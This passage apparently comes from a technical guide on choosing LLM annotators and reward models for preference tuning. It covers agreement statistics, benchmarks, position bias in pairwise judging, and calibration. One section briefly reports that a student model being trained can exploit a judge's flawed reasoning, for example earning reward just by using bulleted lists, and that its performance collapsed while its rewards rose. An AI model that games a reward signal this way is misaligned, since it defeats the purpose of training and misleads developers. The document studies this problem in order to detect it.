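Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each side uses two verdicts equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. Dsouza and Kovatchev report a kappa of 0.40 between people, using a version that penalises opposite choices more than cases where one person makes a choice and the other has no preference. After they removed the 13% of pairs with the sharpest disagreements, kappa rose to 0.64. The same annotator will therefore score higher on a calibration set cleaned this way.

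### What 500 pairs can resolve

An annotator that agrees with people on 75% of 500 pairs has a 95% interval of

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} = 0.038$$

or 3.8 points either side, from about 71% to 79%. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs. Extra labels on the same pairs make each label more reliable, but they don't count as extra pairs.

This is enough to separate the company's two candidates, at 65% and 80%. Suppose it finds another inexpensive annotator that scores 69%. The intervals for 65% and 69% overlap, and a test that treats the two scores as independent would show no significant difference. But both annotators labelled the same pairs, and most of the uncertainty comes from pairs that both got right or both got wrong. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that one annotator got right and the other got wrong.

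| | New annotator right | New annotator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap annotator right | 290 | 35 |
| Cheap annotator wrong | 55 | 120 |

If the two were equally good, each of the 90 pairs on which only one was right would be as likely to favour either. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(55-35)^2}{55+35} = 4.44$$

and chance alone would produce a division this uneven about 4% of the time. The new annotator is probably better, though the 95% interval for its lead runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points. The same four-point lead would be much less convincing if the annotators had differed on 190 pairs, divided 105 to 85. The statistic would then be 2.1, which chance produces about 15% of the time.

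The company could make this comparison more cheaply by running both annotators over several thousand unlabelled pairs and paying people to label only those where the verdicts differ. When both annotators must pick one of the two responses, pairs on which they agree don't help to compare them. This method would show which annotator is better, but not how often either is right.

Testing many candidates can make the best one look better than it is. If the company tries ten equally good prompts on the same 500 pairs and keeps the best scorer, its score will be too high by up to about 3 points. The company can check whether the lead is real by setting aside 100 or 200 pairs for a final test.

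### Where the mistakes fall

Two annotators can have the same average agreement with human labels and still train very different student models. In the invented figures below, people preferred the longer response in half of the 500 pairs and the shorter one in the other half.

| Pairs | Annotator 1 agrees | Annotator 2 agrees |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer response | 75% | 95% |
| People preferred the shorter response | 75% | 55% |
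| All pairs | 75% | 75% |

Ninety percent of Annotator 2's mistakes favour the longer response, so its labels would teach the student to be wordy. Sorting the pairs only by length difference could miss this, so the comparison also has to account for whether people chose the longer or shorter response.

The company's cheap annotator looked almost as good as the strong one, assuming both got every clear pair right. Splitting the calibration set by response gap tests that assumption. If 150 of the 500 pairs have a clear winner and the cheap annotator makes no mistakes on them, its error rate on clear pairs is probably below 2%. Even a few mistakes on those pairs would weaken the case for using the cheap annotator.

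Scores also vary by task. On *RewardBench 2*, a public test of reward models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a trained scorer called INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4 used as a prompted judge both averaged 76.5. Claude scored higher on factual accuracy (82.7 to 74.1) but lower on safety (89.5 to 96.4), so the choice between them could matter a good deal for a medical chatbot.

With 100 pairs per task, the interval around 75% widens to 8.5 points on either side, so only large differences will be detectable. Choosing two or three splits in advance makes sense, because if the company tries twenty, at least one will probably look alarming by chance.

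### What the public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can narrow the list of candidates before the company tests any of them. Many are designed for reward models, including trained scorers that could serve as annotators, but they can also be used to test prompted judges.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are unpublished requests from real users. In most domains the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The Ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers to others. In mid-2025 the top score was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained scorer with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. The hardest domain was precise instructions,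 such as answering without the letter "u", where the top scorer got 66.3.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report more recent results in *R-Align*. They converted RewardBench 2 into pairs, which makes it easier, and also used human preferences from HelpSteer3 and human votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena. The figures are percentages of pairs on which each prompted judge matched the benchmark's label.

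| Judge | RewardBench 2, as pairs | HelpSteer3 | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 93.4 | 77.5 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 93.1 | 79.9 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0 | 78.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 74.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85.3 | 72.8 | 60.4 |

The smallest model is only about 5 to 8 points behind GPT-5-chat in each column. On the Arena votes, Gemini 3 Pro scores lower than Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model. Progress on these votes has been slow. Frick, Li and colleagues, who collected them, already measured 67.7% for GPT-4o in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Human disagreement is a likely reason, since even a more capable judge can't predict which response an individual voter will choose when the two are nearly tied. The models in the table date from 2025. The frontier models of late 2026 may do better, but scores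 on the RewardBench 2 pairs have little room to rise.

Other benchmarks test particular skills. JudgeBench (2024) uses difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small changes in content and resistance to style bias, while RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, and reports that its scores are more closely linked to the quality of the tuned model than those of other benchmarks.

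### How well accuracy predicts the student

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model will perform in some uses much better than in others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Performance on this task had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They then used 17 reward models to tune a student model by reinforcement learning. The weakest reward models produced worse students, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced students of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the student when they had started from a different base model.

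Frick and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the company's situation. Nine reward models labelled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to the same 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to tune a separate copy of Llama on each set of labels. Chatbot Arena users then compared the tuned models blind, casting 12,190 votes.

| Source of the labels | Student's Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
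| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| No preference tuning | 1178 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

The intervals are about 10 points either side. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, did not improve the student, while one with 7 billion did. All nine reward models had done well on the original RewardBench, but among them, higher scores were associated with worse students. Accuracy on the Arena votes predicted the students' ranking better than any other measure. The overall correlation was 0.77, rising to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. With only nine students, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

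Two recent papers offer more support for using accurate annotators. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on preferences from eight sources. The average win rate was 37.7% with a prompted judge and 48.8% with the paper's own 8-billion-parameter reward model. *RightDiff* (2026) reports that its judge was better at telling responses apart and produced a better student, and that students tuned on rival labels did worse once the benchmark corrected for length. In both papers, the best annotator was the one the paper introduced, and language models graded the students, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, an 11-point gap suggests that the choice between reasonable annotators matters.

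Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the strongest version of the opposite claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They saved reward models at many stages of training, with accuracy from 64% to 77% on factuality and from 49% to 69% on relevance, and used them to tune small T5 language models by reinforcement learning. The best language models came from moderately accurate reward models. But the evaluators were three other reward models with accuracy between 70% and 78%, hardly more accurate than the best reward models being tested. The experiment also used only one dataset. The result is suggestive, but it is a poor reason to choose a less accurate annotator on purpose.

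### Why an accurate scorer can be a poor teacher

Razin and colleagues offer a better-supported explanation, which applies to reinforcement learning. The student writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. In a simplified setting, the push on a response $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the student's average reward. Take two equally likely responses. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the push on the better one is 0.005. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.2, which is forty times larger. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, so their accuracy is the same, but the student learns far faster from the second.

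Razin and colleagues prove that a student learns slowly when the reward variance, the spread of scores across its likely responses, is low. They tested this by taking the reward model that defined correct answers in their experiment and narrowing the range of its scores without changing the ranking. The altered model was still perfectly accurate, but it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter student more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the student's own response pairs correctly. After one pass over the data, the correlation with the student's true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and 0.94 for variance and accuracy combined. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because the student has more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

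Some of a reward model's mistakes may even help the student. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can get stuck on a mediocre response that it already gives often. A reward model that wrongly scores this response very low can help the student find a better one. Mistakes about responses the student almost never writes have little effect. Shang and colleagues therefore weighted each mistake by its likely harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the student's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

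Little of this applies directly to DPO on stored labels. The stored pairs don't include the scores, so low reward variance can't slow the student's training. The poor results in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment must have another cause, possibly the way they built the pairs. The chosen response was the highest-scoring of 16, and picking the top score favours whichever response the reward model overrates most. That fault would have little effect on the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

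An annotator can also pick the right response for the wrong reason. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. They used each judge to tune the same student model by reinforcement learning. The student kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even as its rewards rose. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In their example, a user is upset about a bad presentation, and a judge correctly picks the kinder reply but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A student trained with such a judge can earn rewards just by using lists.

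The percentages come from one pair of judges. They also partly measure similarity to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote most of the reference explanations and checked the judges' explanations against them. A judge's written reasons may not reflect what decided its verdict. Still, reading the reasons behind 50 correct verdicts takes an afternoon and can reveal a pattern that the agreement figure doesn't show.

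Accuracy on the company's own pairs is good for rejecting weak candidates but less reliable for ranking the rest. If two finalists are close, the company can tune two small student models, each on 10,000 pairs labelled by one finalist, and have people compare the results.

### Tests that need no human labels

Some mistakes can be found without human labels because an annotator's verdicts contradict each other. The annotator may change its choice when the two responses swap positions. It may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case at least one verdict must be wrong.

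Feng and colleagues built a test called SAGE on these two checks. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. They count the fewest verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13 models they tested, the average was 1.1 when the answers came from models of very different ability and 4.1 when they all came from the same model. So at least 4% of its verdicts on the easier set and 14% on the harder one were wrong. Nearly all of these errors came from changes in display order rather than circular preferences.

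The true error rate can be much higher than this minimum, because a judge can be consistently wrong. A rule that always picks the longer response would never contradict itself, but when Frick and colleagues tested a simple verbosity baseline on pairs with one correct answer, it was right 46% of the time, and only 31% on code. Trained scorers that give each response one fixed number also pass both checks automatically, because those numbers always produce a consistent ranking, so passing is not evidence that they are accurate.

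Among the 13 prompted judges, the less consistent ones generally made more errors. Feng and colleagues report that inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2 questions, and about 0.8 with error rates on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct was more consistent than GPT-5-chat on both sets of answers, even though GPT-5-chat was 8 points more accurate in Lai and colleagues' test on RewardBench 2 pairs. A company choosing between the two on consistency alone would probably pick the less accurate model.

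The checks are worth running first because they cost little. Feng and colleagues estimate that all 19,500 verdicts cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model. The company can check for order effects on the pairs it already has, but checking for circular preferences would require generating at least one more response to each prompt.

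## Showing the responses in both orders

When a prompted judge compares two responses, their order can decide the verdict. If the company's annotator picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, it has picked the first response both times, so its verdicts give no reason to prefer either one. The swap test checks for this by running the comparison in both orders. If the judge picks a different response in each order, the pair has flipped.

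In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early systematic study of language models as judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that every judge they tested had a strong position bias, and most favoured the response shown first. But the judges always called two identical answers a tie, so a developer who checks for this bias by showing the same response twice could easily miss it.

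Wang, Li and colleagues proposed a remedy the same year in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. In their balanced position calibration, the judge evaluates each pair in both orders and the developer averages the results. Later papers usually call this swap-and-average.

Fine-tuning a judge does not necessarily remove the bias. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes a judge fine-tuned for comparing answers that still preferred the first one.

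### Bias and random wavering

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two measures for the swap test. Position consistency is how often a judge picks the same response in both orders. Preference fairness is how much the judge favours one position over the other. A developer needs both because a judge can change its choice on a close pair at random, without favouring either position.

Suppose the company runs its strong annotator on the 500 calibration pairs in both orders and 150 of them flip. The consistency figure is 70%, however those flips are divided between the two positions. If the annotator picked whichever response came first on 75 of the flipped pairs and whichever came second on the other 75, wavering is enough to explain the flips. If the split is 120 to 30, the annotator clearly favours the first position.

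Published inconsistency rates often mix the two causes. Feng and colleagues ran three judges on 1,120 pairs in both orders and counted every pair where the two verdicts differed, including those where a win became a tie. The rate was 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Llama's figure is too high for wavering alone to explain. If display order had no effect, a judge would be inconsistent on at most two thirds of pairs, a limit it would reach only by choosing A, B and a tie at random and equally often. The other two figures are below that limit, so they could come from bias, wavering or both.

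### Judges lean in different directions

Newer judges don't all favour the first response. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed three models a sample of 1,000 pairs of news summaries, each in both orders. The prompt allowed ties and asked for a single-letter answer. The table shows the number of pairs on which the verdict depended on the order.

| Judge | Verdict changed | First picked twice | Second picked twice | Other changes |
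|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three leaned towards the second response, Claude Haiku 4.5 so strongly that its verdict on a single order was nearly worthless. This may be partly due to the prompt. But Haiku is also sensitive to order outside news summaries. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on three other sets of comparisons and included Haiku among the five order-sensitive judges used for a stress test.

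*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports an equally extreme case in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgments when shown the same two responses in both orders. No single correction works for all models, so a developer has to measure the size and direction of the bias using the same annotator and prompt that will label the data.

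### Whether weaker annotators flip more

Weaker judges usually change their verdict more often when the two responses are swapped, though there are many exceptions. The figures below come from SAGE, the consistency test by Feng and colleagues, and are the percentages of pairs on which each judge gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders.

| Judge | Answers of different quality | Similar answers |
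|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 12.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5-chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

The human figures aren't quite comparable, because different people judged the two orders, so ordinary disagreement between people counts as inconsistency.

The strongest judge here is the most consistent across the two orders, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama is the least consistent on similar answers. Between them, size doesn't reliably predict consistency. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct flipped less than the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the 70-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' data had close to the maximum possible position bias.

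The quality gap between the responses matters at least as much as the choice of judge. Every judge in the table flipped more than twice as often on similar answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also found that the quality gap has a large effect on position bias, while the difference in length does not.

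This suggests why weak judges flip more. If a judge barely detects the difference between two responses, even a slight bias towards one position decides the verdict. A weak annotator can therefore flip more often than a strong one with the same bias.

### Reducing flips at the source

Some changes to the judge or its prompt reduce flips before any correction. Feng and colleagues had judges write one list of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This cut inconsistency on similar answers by 16.1%. They attribute the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next.

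Training a judge on preference data usually helped too. When the answers were similar, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was inconsistent on 81.5% of pairs, while M-Prometheus-7B, a judge fine-tuned from it, was inconsistent on 52.8%. But JudgeLRM-3B was inconsistent on 75.7%, compared with 68.7% for the model it was trained from.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes judges more consistent across the two orders. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent at higher reasoning settings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the judgments from the two orders with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between them, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the judges without written reasoning had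 fewer extreme reversals, though their average difference was not always smaller. A developer should probably test prompts with and without written reasoning.

Adding more judges costs more and helps only slightly. Feng and colleagues combined three strong models into a panel, which was inconsistent on 24.5% of similar pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Debates between copies of a model usually made the results worse. All three judges that Zhang and colleagues used leaned towards the second response, so their biases would add up when combined, although the paper suggests that combining different judges cancels their biases.

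### What each correction does to one pair

None of these changes removes the bias, so the pipeline still has to correct for it. A small model shows what the corrections do:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(d + b)$$

Here $d$ is how much better the judge finds the first response than the second, on the same scale as the Bradley-Terry rewards, and $b$ is a bonus for being shown first. A negative $b$ favours the second position.

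If one response leads by 0.5 and the judge has $b = 1$, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%, when it comes first. When it comes second, the other response gets the bonus, and that probability falls to $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%. An unbiased judge would pick the better response 62.2% of the time.

| Method | Calls per pair | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1 | 82% or 38% correct, depending on the layout |
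| Random order | 1 | 59.8% correct |
| Keep consistent verdicts | 2 | keeps 42% of such pairs, 73% of them correct |
| Treat flips as ties | 2 | the same verdicts, with 58% ties |
| Average the probabilities | 2 | 59.8% for the better response |
| Average the log-odds | 2 | 62.2% for the better response |
| Subtract a fitted $b$ | 1, plus a test sample | 62.2% for the better response |

A fixed order causes a systematic error when it correlates with another property of the responses, such as which model wrote them. If the company always shows the student's own response first and another model's second, this judge will favour the student's responses throughout the dataset.

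Randomising the order takes no extra compute and turns position bias into random error. For this pair, 59.8% of the labels are then correct, compared with 62.2% from an unbiased judge. The student's average training signal is proportional to how far this share exceeds 50%, so the bias still removes about a fifth of it.

Keeping only consistent verdicts requires a second call per pair, which doubles the labelling cost. The better response wins both times with probability $0.82 \times 0.38 = 0.31$ and loses both times with probability $0.18 \times 0.62 = 0.11$. So 42% of pairs get a consistent verdict, and 73% of those verdicts are correct.

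An unbiased judge would also be right on 73% of its consistent verdicts, because the biased judge gives each response the bonus once, and the two bonuses cancel. But the unbiased judge would give consistent verdicts on more pairs, 53% of them. So the bias leaves the company with fewer pairs but doesn't make the verdicts on those pairs less accurate.

These figures assume that the two calls are independent. If a response contains a confident false claim that fools the judge in both orders, the verdicts will agree and both will be wrong. In practice, verdicts that agree may therefore be less accurate than these figures.

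Treating flips as ties keeps the pairs in the dataset, but the standard DPO loss requires one response to be preferred. The pipeline can instead give such a pair a soft label of 50–50. This has no effect on the student at the start of training. Later, if training on other pairs has made one of the two responses much more likely relative to the other, the label counteracts that change. This could be useful if the responses differ mainly in length or format.

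### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

When a judge returns probabilities, the developer can average their log-odds across the two orders. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the inverse of the logistic function $\sigma$. In the example, the better response has log-odds of 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. These average to 0.5, the true lead, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 62.2%. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 59.8%, which is too close to 50%.

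This difference doesn't affect ordinary DPO labels. The two probabilities average more than 50% exactly when the two log-odds add up to more than zero, so both methods always choose the same response. The difference matters when the pipeline uses the number itself, for instance as a soft label like those of Lee and colleagues, or as a measure of confidence.

A practical weakness of log-odds is that they become very large in magnitude near 0% and 100%. If a judge produces a probability of 99.99% in one order and 10% in the other, the first figure will dominate the average. Many judges produce probabilities this extreme, and some services return no probabilities at all.

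### Estimating the position term

The developer can also calculate the bias from the two log-odds. Zhang and colleagues point out that their sum depends only on quality and their difference only on position. In the example, half the sum is 0.5, which is $d$, and half the difference is 1, which is $b$. From one order alone, the developer would see only the 1.5, which could equally be a lead of 1.5 with no bias.

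If the judge returns only verdicts, the flips are enough to estimate $b$. Under the same model, with independent calls, the ratio between the two kinds of flip is

$$\frac{P(\text{first picked twice})}{P(\text{second picked twice})} = e^{2b}$$

The quality difference cancels, so the ratio is the same for close and clear pairs. It follows that

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{n_{\text{first}}}{n_{\text{second}}}$$

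where the two counts are the numbers of pairs on which the judge picked the first or the second response twice.

GPT-4o-mini's counts of 27 and 273 give $b = -1.16$. Zhang and colleagues used a much more elaborate method that also models human raters, and got the equivalent of −1.14 on this scale. Either estimate means that GPT-4o-mini picks the first of two equally good responses about 24% of the time, excluding ties. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the simple formula gives −0.29 and their method gives −0.22. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimates differ more, at −3.3 and −4.7, but the simple one depends on a single pair.

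The elaborate method isn't necessarily better. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, it recovered only 70% of the bias they had given one judge, though it correctly found almost no bias in the other.

For the company's strong annotator, the 120-to-30 split gives $b = 0.69$, with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.89. If the annotator returns probabilities, the company can subtract 0.69 from the log-odds of the first response and label the remaining pairs with one call each. The test takes 1,000 calls, while showing every pair in both orders would take 100,000 extra calls.

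This saving relies on the bias being roughly the same for every pair. The company can check by estimating $b$ separately for, say, coding questions and creative writing. If the values differ a lot, a single correction will leave some tasks with the original bias and may give others a bias in the opposite direction.

Whatever method it chooses, the company should record which response came first. If the file stores only the chosen and rejected responses, nobody can estimate position bias from it later.

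### Why a biased judge can look insensitive

Correcting for order can also change which annotator looks best. Liu and colleagues study sensitivity, which is how strongly a judge's preferences respond to a difference in quality. A judge with twice the sensitivity has twice the log-odds for the same pair. Some methods for combining judges down-weight or drop those with low sensitivity.

Swap-and-average removes the preference for one position but still understates sensitivity. The example pair shows this on a small scale. Its averaged probability of 59.8% corresponds to log-odds of 0.395, only 79% of the true 0.5. For nearly equal responses, Liu and colleagues show that the remaining share of the sensitivity is

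$$1 - D^2$$

where $D$ is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. A judge that picks the first one 90% of the time has $D = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so its measured sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. Randomising the order leads to the same underestimate, because it produces the same average.

This happens because a strong position bonus pushes the judge's probability of preferring a given response close to 100% in one order and close to 0% in the other. Near these extremes, a small difference in quality barely changes the probability, so the average stays near 50% and understates the judge's sensitivity to quality.

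Liu and colleagues' method, OSCAR, adds a position term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, along with terms for response length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. To test the predicted loss of sensitivity on real judgments, they estimated each judge's position term on 594 questions, then measured the judge's sensitivity on 198 others with and without that term. For the 15 judges with usable results, the loss closely matched the formula's prediction. Including the position term raised Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67.

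The correction is much smaller for most judges. After swap-and-average, the median judge still had 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, while Llama-4-Scout had 54%. A developer with a mildly biased annotator can reasonably ignore the problem.

Ignoring position bias can lead to a poor choice of annotator when a candidate is strongly biased. On judgments of UltraFeedback responses, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity without a position term in the analysis and 15th with one. A rule that dropped the three lowest judges would have removed it without the term and kept it with the term.

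The position term can't create a preference that the annotator doesn't have. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which almost always chose the first response, had an estimated sensitivity of zero even after the correction.

Better predictions of a judge's verdicts also don't guarantee much better predictions of human verdicts. Across four datasets, adding the position term reduced the error (log loss) in predicting the judges' verdicts by 14% to 23%. When Liu and colleagues used the resulting scores to predict human votes on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, the error fell by only about 1.5%. The term did correct the order of the top two models on MT-Bench to match the human ranking.

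### What a few human comparisons add

Even a judge with no position bias may have different preferences from people. To handle this, Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, first fits a position term and a set of scores for each judge, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the scores the judges share.

Cai and colleagues fit the position term directly because probabilities averaged over the two orders don't behave like differences between scores. Suppose a judge scores A above B by 1 and B above C by 1, and so A above C by 2. With a large position bonus of 3, the averaged probabilities have log-odds of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.54. The last figure should be 0.40, the sum of the other two, so no single set of scores can fit all three.

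In its simplest form, the second stage keeps the judges' shared scores and uses the human comparisons only to scale them up or down. In the example pair, people's choices could show that the 0.395 should be 0.5. To rank 20 models from human votes alone, a developer has to estimate 19 differences. With the judges' scores fixed, the developer estimates only one number, and the expected error from limited votes is about 19 times smaller.

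Stretching the scores can't fix a wrong ranking. If people and judges disagree about which model is better, the error remains however many votes the developer collects. Cai and colleagues therefore add a version that sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each setting predicts unseen human votes. With only 2,000 machine judgments, this version improved as human votes accumulated, while the fixed version hardly changed.

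On Chatbot Arena data, rankings from human votes alone needed 800 comparisons before the scores were finite in every trial. Both versions of DIAL agreed well with the held-out human ranking with fewer comparisons. DIAL's position term also helped when Cai and colleagues showed 95% of the pairs in one order. DIAL stayed stable, while a method that pooled the judgments and ignored order got much worse.

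OSCAR and DIAL rank models that appear in many comparisons. Most responses in the company's 100,000 pairs appear only once, so the company can't estimate a separate score for each response from repeated comparisons. It can still estimate the position term, which all the pairs share, and use its 500 human-labelled pairs to check whether the corrected log-odds are too large or too small.

### Order effects when scoring one response

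Scoring each response in a separate prompt avoids comparing responses, but the order of the possible scores can still affect the judge's choice. Xu and colleagues gave judges one response and a rubric describing each of five possible scores. They varied the order of the scores so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time.

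On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the first and last almost equally often. Scores also changed with the order of the criteria when one prompt covered several, such as coherence and relevance.

This could affect any pipeline that builds pairs from ratings. In the experiments with several responses per prompt, changing only the order of the rubric changed the top-rated response on 15% to 41% of prompts. In a pipeline like *Tulu 3*'s, the top-rated response becomes the chosen response in each pair, so such a change would directly alter the training data.

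Averaging over several rubric orders reduces the bias, and randomly chosen orders worked about as well as a carefully balanced set. For judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. But agreement with human ratings improved mainly for judges with a strong bias, so the extra calls would help little for a judge like GPT-OSS-120B.

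Scoring each response separately may also produce a different winner than comparing the two directly. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-chat's scores and its pairwise verdicts agreed on 78% of pairs when the answers clearly differed, but on only 42% when they were similar. Switching to separate scores therefore amounts to switching annotators, and the company should test the new method against human labels as it would any other candidate.

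### What happens when flipped pairs are dropped

Dropping flips reduces the share of close pairs in the student's training data, because flips are most common on those pairs. Suppose 30,000 of the company's 100,000 pairs have a clear winner with a lead of 3, the other 70,000 have a lead of 0.3, and the annotator has a position bonus of 1. Keeping only consistent verdicts leaves about 26,000 clear pairs and 28,000 close ones, which raises the share of clear pairs from 30% to 48%.

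The student then trains on fewer fine distinctions, such as which of two good explanations is slightly easier to follow. These may be what a fairly capable student most needs to learn. If both responses come from the student, most pairs may be close in quality, and the filter could remove much of the dataset.

How much the company loses depends on what it would otherwise do with these pairs. Under the simple model, a flipped pair labelled in one random order is equally likely to be labelled correctly or wrongly. For 1,000 copies of the earlier example pair, random order gives about 598 correct labels and 402 wrong ones, while keeping only consistent verdicts gives about 309 correct and 114 wrong. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 195 in both cases, so the filter has removed only noise.

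Averaging the log-odds does better because it would pick the response the judge rates higher for all 1,000 pairs, including those on which sampled verdicts flip. Dropping the flipped pairs therefore discards information if the annotator returns usable probabilities. On close pairs, though, the judge's slight preference will often be wrong.

For everyday conversation, losing close pairs may do little harm. Tao and Li's student model did about as well when they left out the pairs on which OPT-125M and people disagreed, which were mostly close. They identified those pairs using human labels rather than a swap test, so their result is only a rough guide to the effect of filtering with a swap test.

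The filter can also change the mix of tasks. When the two answers were similar, GPT-5-chat was inconsistent on 57% of pairs that tested precise instruction-following, but on only 29% of those about mathematics. If the company started with equal numbers of both and kept only consistent verdicts, mathematics would make up 62% of the remaining pairs. The company can restore the balance by labelling more instruction-following pairs, but those that pass the filter will still be mostly the easy ones.

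## Finding out when an annotator's confidence can be trusted

A swap test shows only whether the verdict on each pair held or flipped. Most annotators can also give a confidence for each label, such as 70% or 95%. If these numbers are reliable, the company could accept the confident labels and, for instance, send the doubtful ones to the strong annotator or give them less weight in training. To find out whether they are reliable, it has to compare them with its 500 human-labelled pairs.

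### Expected calibration error

An annotator is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the labels it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should agree with people, and the same should hold at every other level. Suppose the company sorts the strong annotator's verdicts on the 500 pairs into four bins.

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Agreement with people | Gap in points |
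|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 62% | 56% | 6 |
| 70–90% | 100 | 82% | 66% | 16 |
| 90–99% | 150 | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| Above 99% | 200 | 99.5% | 93% | 6.5 |

The annotator is overconfident in every bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs fall in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the agreement rate in that bin and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence. For the table this gives

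$$0.1 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 16 + 0.3 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 6.5 = 10.9$$

points, which papers usually write as 0.109. Because all the gaps run in the same direction, it also equals the difference between the annotator's average confidence, 90.9%, and its overall agreement, 80%.

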